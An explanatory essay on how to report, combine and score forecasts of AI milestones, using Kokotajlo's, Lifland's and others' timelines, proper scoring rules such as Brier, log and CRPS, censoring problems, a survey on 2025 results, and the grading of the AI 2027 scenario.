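AGI forecasts usually give a single year, so readers can't tell whether a later revision was a surprise. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. Without a range for the first prediction, readers can't tell whether he already thought in 1988 that AGI might not arrive until 2040.

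The table uses the same two invented forecasts as before, one narrow (s = 0.5) and one wide (s = 1.5), each with a median wait of four years.

| Format | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One date | 4 years | 4 years |
| 25%, 50% and 75% dates | 2.9, 4 and 5.6 years | 1.5, 4 and 11 years |
| 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% dates | 1.8, 2.9, 4, 5.6 and 9.1 years | 0.3, 1.5, 4, 11 and 47 years |
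| Chance within 1 year and within 10 | 0.3% and 97% | 18% and 73% |
| A sentence with two dates (10% and 90%) | "Unlikely within 2 years, very likely within 8" | "Unlikely within 7 months, very likely within 27 years" |

Only the single date hides the difference completely. Three percentiles show it, and five also show how far the wide forecast extends. The chance by a given date is most useful to someone with a deadline, but whether it shows the difference depends on the date chosen. If a reporter had asked only about the next four years, both forecasters would have answered 50%.

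One reader told Ord that most of his friends couldn't use a distribution without spending an hour working through it on paper. The reader had told people that AI might transform the world between 2030 and 2040, and they had found this too vague to use. Another reader proposed giving three or five percentiles, since American universities publish the middle range of their students' admission test scores and families seem able to use it. The first reader thought that over 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two.

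Both relied on impressions and cited no experiment. The universities' practice shows that many families have seen such ranges, but not that the families read them correctly. Test scores are also easier to picture than a forecast's percentiles, because the scores belong to many existing students, while the percentiles describe an event that will happen once, if at all.

Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The reader thought this would work for policymakers, though less well for his friends. But "can't rule out" could describe a chance of 2% or 40%. A commenter on the January correction advised the AI Futures Project to use a standard list of probability words consistently. Adding numbers is simpler. Interpolating Kokotajlo's January curve gives a chance of TED-AI of roughly 37% before 2030 and 80% before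 2040. "More than a one in three chance before 2030, and about four in five before 2040" is no longer than Ord's wording and much harder to misread.

If a milestone is vague, a forecast of it will be unclear in any format. When Lifland announced his new median for a Superhuman AI Researcher in November 2026, he added that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Lifland also gave no probability for this worry, so a headline saying he forecast extinction within a year would have misstated both the event and how likely he thought it was.

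Precise milestones also have a drawback. A commenter objected that Ord's definition of transformative AI covers several events, such as AI becoming able to take over the world and half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. Ord accepted that these could come at different times. But he thought a stricter test, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, would lead people to argue about the last 1%, which people might keep doing for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with the danger. A reporter can't settle this trade-off, but can quote the forecaster's own definition instead of replacing it with "AGI".

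### Combining several forecasts

A reader of the August update told the AI Futures Project that it was very odd to see divergent forecasts from one team. A report can avoid this by combining the forecasts into one, but the result depends on the method it uses to combine them.

One way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities for each date, as AI Impacts does in its surveys. Another is to average the dates that forecasters give for each probability, starting with their 10% dates, then their 50% dates, their 90% dates and so on. The waits until those dates can be averaged in the ordinary way or geometrically, which for three forecasters means multiplying their waits together and taking the cube root.

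In 2023, for example, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of remote work. Suppose each forecast is lognormal with s = 1, which simplifies what they published.

| Method | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Within 3 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2.1 years | 12.8 years | 76 years | 15% | 17% |
| Average the quantiles geometrically | 3.5 years | 12.8 years | 46 years | 7% | 9% |
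| Average the quantiles ordinarily | 5.3 years | 19 years | 68 years | 3% | 17% |

Under the first method, the median is the date at which the three probabilities average 50%. This happens after 12.8 years, when they are about 88%, 49% and 13%. The geometric method gives the same median to one decimal place, because (4 × 13 × 40)^(1/3) = 12.8. But averaging the probabilities gives about twice the chance of arrival within three years, and of a wait longer than 50 years, than the geometric method does.

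The tails differ because the methods treat disagreement differently. When all three forecasts have s = 1, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast that also has s = 1, so the disagreement between them adds no uncertainty. Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement as extra uncertainty. The variance of the logarithm of the wait is then each person's own variance, 1, plus the variance between their centres, 0.88, which gives a combined standard deviation of √1.88, or about 1.37.

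Averaging probabilities suits a reader who thinks any of the three forecasts could be right and can't tell which. It treats each forecast as equally likely to be the correct one. Ord takes this approach when he says one could do a lot worse than a mixture of these three forecasts. Geometric averaging makes more sense if the three forecasters are estimating the same thing and differ mainly because of random errors, since the errors partly cancel. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed about how AI would develop, so averaging probabilities fits their forecasts better.

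The ordinary average of the quantiles is a poor choice for such different waits, because the longest one dominates. It gives a 3% chance of arrival within three years, even though the forecaster with the shortest median gives 39%. Whichever method a report uses, it should name it and include the separate forecasts. A reader who sees only "12.8 years" cannot tell that one of the three forecasters expected to wait about a third as long and another about three times as long.

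### A model paragraph

The paragraph below reports Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August 2026 forecasts in a form a newspaper could print. It compares them with the AI Futures Project's April dates and ends with the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, so that readers don't mistake the August dates for current ones.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening by November 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by January 2030. Both were very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would happen by January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after April 2030 or never. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October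 2070. The two are colleagues who use the same forecasting model but enter their own estimates. In April, their 50% dates were mid-2028 and mid-2030, though they had not made clear whether those dates allowed for a slowdown. In November, after a report that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, both forecast a more advanced milestone, saying that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed its development.

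## Scoring forecasters whose medians differ

If we compare two forecasters by whose median date was closer to a milestone's arrival, a small difference in when it arrives can decide the winner. Suppose one forecaster's median was two years away and the other's was four. If the milestone arrives after three years, they tie, because both medians are off by a year. If it arrives a month earlier, the forecaster with the two-year median wins, but that month is very little evidence that he understood AI better.

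*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) explains that forecasters who want to keep the distance between their median and the actual date small on average should report the median they believe. But nothing else in the forecast affects this score. The two earlier forecasts with a median wait of four years, one narrow and one wide, would tie whatever happened, even if the milestone arrived within a year, which was almost impossible under the narrow forecast.

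The measure is also unfair to anyone who gave a statistic other than a median. Critics who score *AI 2027* by how far 2027 is from the real date are treating its most likely year as a median.

### Three scores for a probability forecast

A better score uses the forecaster's probabilities. It should be a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect to do best only by stating what they believe. Simple scores often fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and her penalty is the distance between her stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the milestone arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. If she says 60%, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she says 100%, it is 0.4, so she can expect a lower penalty by exaggerating.

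The **Brier score** removes that incentive by squaring the distance. For the question of whether a milestone will arrive by date X,

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the milestone arrives by X and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecaster can now expect a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.4 if she says 100%. Lower is better for this score and for the two below.

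The **log score** uses the exact arrival date, t:

log score = −ln f(t)

Here f(t) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at that date, in probability per year. A forecaster whose curve was at 20% a year when the milestone arrived scores 1.61, and one whose curve was at 5% a year scores 3.00. The difference is 1.39, and e^1.39 ≈ 4, so the first forecaster gave four times as much probability to what happened. If the two seemed equally credible beforehand, the odds are now four to one in favour of the first.

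The **continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** adds up the Brier scores for every possible date X. If F(x) is the forecaster's probability of arrival by date x, then

CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(x)² dx + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(x))² dx

The first integral is the penalty for probability placed on dates before the milestone arrived, and the second is the penalty for probability placed on dates after it arrived. The score is in years. If the forecaster gave one date with complete certainty, the score equals the number of years between that date and the actual one.

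The log score and the CRPS can rank forecasts differently. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, plot both scores for a skewed forecast. The log score is best if the event comes at the forecast's most likely time, and the CRPS is best if the event comes at its median.

### A worked case

If the two forecasters with median waits of two and four years both give lognormal forecasts with s = 1, their CRPS values for arrival at year 3 come from the lognormal formula that Jordan and colleagues list.

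| Result and score | Median of 2 years | Median of 4 years | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrival at year 3** | | | |
| Distance from the median | 1 year | 1 year | Neither |
| Log score | 2.10 | 2.06 | Later forecaster, barely |
| Brier score for "by year 3" | 0.12 | 0.38 | Earlier forecaster |
| CRPS | 0.71 years | 1.18 years | Earlier forecaster |
| **No arrival by year 3** | | | |
| Log score | 1.07 | 0.49 | Later forecaster |
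| Brier score for "by year 3" | 0.43 | 0.15 | Later forecaster |
| CRPS, counting only the first 3 years | 0.51 years | 0.13 years | Later forecaster |

If the milestone arrives at year 3, the log scores differ by only 0.04, or odds of 1.04 to 1. The two curves cross at √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 years, so they have almost the same height at year 3.

On the same result, the CRPS is clearly better for the earlier forecaster. The later forecaster's curve is just as wide as his in ratios, but twice as wide in years. About 1.05 years of her 1.18-year score comes from dates after the arrival, when she still thought the milestone might not have come. The earlier forecaster has the better CRPS for any arrival up to about 3.9 years, which is nearly the later forecaster's median. The CRPS is still proper. If the later forecaster's probabilities are correct, she will have the better CRPS on average over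 many such events, because the earlier forecaster's large penalties on late arrivals will outweigh his frequent small wins. But the CRPS is a poor guide to who was right about a single event.

If the milestone has not arrived by year 3, each forecaster's log score is −ln(1 − F(3)). The earlier forecaster gave a 34% chance that it would not arrive by then and the later one gave 61%, so the evidence favours the later forecaster by about 1.8 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now be about 64% confident that she was right.

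Even an extreme result would leave doubt. Arrival within six months would be unexpected for both, and arrival at exactly six months would favour the earlier forecaster by only 3.3 to 1. Arrival at year 10 would favour the later one by 2.4 to 1. Suppose we want odds of 20 to 1 before declaring a winner. When one of two lognormal forecasts with the same s is correct, the average advantage in log score per event is

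d² / 2, where d = ln(m₂ / m₁) / s

Here d = ln 2 = 0.69, so the average advantage is 0.24. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which would take about 12 independent events of this kind. The arrival of the first Automated Coder is only one event, and later milestones such as TED-AI would not be independent of it, because whatever delays the first will usually delay the rest.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts are further apart, so a result would be more informative. Using the same interpolation, if no Automated Coder existed by January 2030, that would favour Lifland by about 4 to 1, because he gave that outcome a 50% chance and Kokotajlo gave it about 12%. Arrival in November 2027, Kokotajlo's median, would favour him by about 2 to 1.

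### Scoring before the milestone arrives

It is a mistake to score only the events that have already happened, as Taggart, Loveday and Louis of Australia's weather bureau show. They simulated 10,000 products that fail after different lengths of time, with five forecasters predicting the failures. One forecaster, Hannah, had the best information and used it correctly. Penny had the same information but thought the last stage before failure would take half as long as it really did.

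After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those failures, Penny, whose forecasts were systematically too early, scored better than Hannah, with an average CRPS of 0.24 against 0.32. This happened because the products that had failed by then were mostly the ones that failed early. Judging AI forecasters only on the milestones reached so far would give the same unfair advantage to people with early dates.

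The remedy is to include every event and score every forecast only up to the same cutoff. A product that hasn't failed by then counts in favor of whoever thought it more likely to last. With a 12-month cutoff, Hannah won with the lower score, 0.48 to 0.56. A cutoff also keeps scores finite when forecasts allow for "never". Without one, a forecaster who gives "never" even a 1% chance gets an infinite CRPS if the milestone arrives, because the penalty accumulates for all future time.

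But no score can distinguish between forecasts that differ only after the period observed, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) notes. In August, Halstead and Kokotajlo both gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, as Lifland and colleagues report. Halstead's 90% date was January 2050, and Kokotajlo's was April 2030. If the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2027, both will get a Brier score of 0.01 for that date, and their disagreement about later dates will remain untested.

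People may also disagree about when the milestone arrived. In the worked case, which forecaster gets the better log score depends on whether a judge dates the arrival at two and a half years or three and a half. The Automated Coder's hypothetical definition leaves room for such a dispute. Forecasters can reduce the problem by agreeing on a judge and a test in advance.

The August dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would void them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) shows that scoring forecasts just on the period before observation ends is sound only if whatever ends it is independent of when the event would have come. A pause probably wouldn't be independent, because governments are most likely to act when AI seems close to a dangerous milestone.

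Suppose that, without government intervention, a milestone would arrive within two years in half of all possible futures, and that governments pause development just before it in half of those. If we discard the futures with a pause, the milestone arrives within two years in only a third of the rest, so a forecaster who correctly said 50% would look too confident. People would also disagree about whether a short pause at one company violated the forecast's no-pause condition.

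Forecasters also revise their dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to December 2030 within about a year, and no single forecast represents his record. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, handles revisions by averaging a forecaster's score over the life of the question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance for the first 80 days of a 100-day question and 90% for the last 20. If the event happens, their average log score is 0.98, where lower is better. Someone who said 60% throughout gets a much better score of 0.51, although the first person's final forecast was closer to the truth.

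This method would suit Kokotajlo and Lifland, who publish new dates every few months. Comparing one man's January forecast with the other's November forecast instead would give the second man ten more months of evidence. The averaged score would still concern a single event, however often the two revised their forecasts.

### How forecasters did on 2025

Near-term questions produce more results, and sooner. At the end of 2024 the publication AI Digest opened a survey on what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited its 421 respondents mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which had a stake in the outcome.

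The sample does not represent AI researchers or the public. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, most had five years or less. Respondents could give an 80% interval for each numerical answer, and about a third did.

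| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
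| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual scores. Some respondents explained their low forecasts for Cybench by saying that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their AI was good at cyberattacks. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the usual assumption of twofold or threefold growth would have given at most $19.2 billion.

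The combined median for FrontierMath looks like the best forecast in the table, apparently because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. A good combined median therefore doesn't show that most respondents understood how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

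The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average 0.26. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters were clearly less successful here than on benchmarks.

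Even simple questions were hard to settle. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. Epoch AI first published an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have done better.

People with shorter timelines did not predict the benchmarks better. On the survey's scale, where higher is better, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). People with early dates lost about as much by overshooting on some benchmarks as they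 gained on others.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

By the autumn of 2026, more results were available to check forecasts against. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with about 18 months of results.

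He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though he thinks only a little, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. "A little" is generous, because an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted.

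Todd's formal forecasts had mixed results. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The results for his other three forecasts were within his intervals. One of these forecasts was that METR's 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected three hours, which AI reached in April. He attributes many of his early errors to assuming that the pace of progress would fall halfway from its fast rate since 2024 to the slower earlier rate.

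AI advanced in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI seemed to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though Todd cautions that formal validation could take several years.

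His method is informal. He estimated how many projections in his March 2025 article had been on track, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He also checked forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and a count that early will find too many underestimates. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the year ends. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by December, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may prove too high, but in October it was still open.

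This bias can't explain the largest misses, such as those on FrontierMath. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found the same pattern in a more systematic check of 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. Participants had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it most.

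### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario against events twice. The grades measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, so 100% means exactly on schedule and 50% means half the speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

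The results behind the 65% vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The total also depends on the averaging method. The group sorted its predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

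In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so that the miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer lowered the average. They also found clear failures. In the scenario, China's government was consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about how much attention the American public would pay to AI.

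To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's calendar. The scenario began in April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal, and the calculation puts full automation of coding at the start of 2027:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

| Pace | Date of coding automation |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | around the start of August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

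The formula assumes a constant pace. In February the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the date for the 65% pace to mid-2028. AI could also speed up its own development by more than the scenario assumed, as the group's estimate of November 2026 implied.

Even the slowest pace in the table gives an earlier date than any median Lifland held before November. Events can move more slowly than the scenario its authors thought most likely and still move faster than their medians implied. So when Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, he is not saying that its authors' medians were accurate.

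The authors had to make many judgements about their own work. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of their 2025 model, but at 66% when compared with the faulty graph they published with it. For the speed-up in AI research, they estimated both the starting point and the result. After publishing the scenario, they decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought, so by late 2025 it had only just reached the level at which the story began. One of the authors told Second Thoughts, a website about AI, that the grade for this prediction was "more of an educated guess". The AI Futures Project told a reader that this lower estimate for early 2025 arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

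Vague predictions leave even more room for disagreement about grades. The scenario described companies updating their models "frequently", and its authors counted this as correct. A reader who took this to mean daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B minus. The same reader asked how the authors could grade the top company's lead without naming the company.

These choices didn't all favour the authors, who also published a spreadsheet that lets others check the numbers. But people who grade themselves can be biased without noticing, and the move from 65% to 70–90% would be more convincing if someone else had fixed the list of predictions and their weights in April 2025.

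### When the dispute is about what benchmarks mean

A good near-term score is evidence about a median only if the near-term result and the milestone depend on the same beliefs. The log score makes this exact. For a forecast that AI will first reach some benchmark score and then the milestone,

log score for both = log score for the benchmark + log score for the milestone, given the benchmark

Near-term questions test only the first part. Suppose two forecasters, Clara and Hugo, disagree about both parts, and AI reaches the benchmark score by 2027.

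| | Clara | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the benchmark score by 2027 | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2030 if AI reaches that score | 70% | 20% |
| Log score for the benchmark | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Added if the milestone arrives by 2030 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Added if it doesn't | 1.20 | 0.22 |

In 2027 Clara is ahead by 0.29, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2030, Hugo finishes ahead by 2 to 1, because he was right about what the benchmark meant. If they had agreed about the benchmark and disagreed only about what it meant, as Lifland and Erdil largely did, they would have tied in 2027.

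Two groups with different median dates predicted 2025 benchmark results about equally well, so their scores are no reason to prefer either group's dates. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue was an exception and grew faster than even the survey's respondents, an optimistic group, expected. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory, where forecasters had fewer trends to extend.

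A later result can sometimes test what a benchmark means. Todd had expected a large gap between answering FrontierMath's questions, whose answers are known, and having new mathematical ideas. If the results reported in September and October 2026 hold up, the gap was much smaller than he thought, and people who took FrontierMath scores seriously were right to do so. These results are evidence about mathematics, where others can check a proof, and weaker evidence about work such as choosing a research direction.

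The superforecasters greatly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. That is a good reason to discount their median of 2047 for AGI to the extent that they based it on expecting slow progress in those scores. But most of these results are no reason to discount it if they based it on doubts about whether high scores lead to AI that can do whole jobs.
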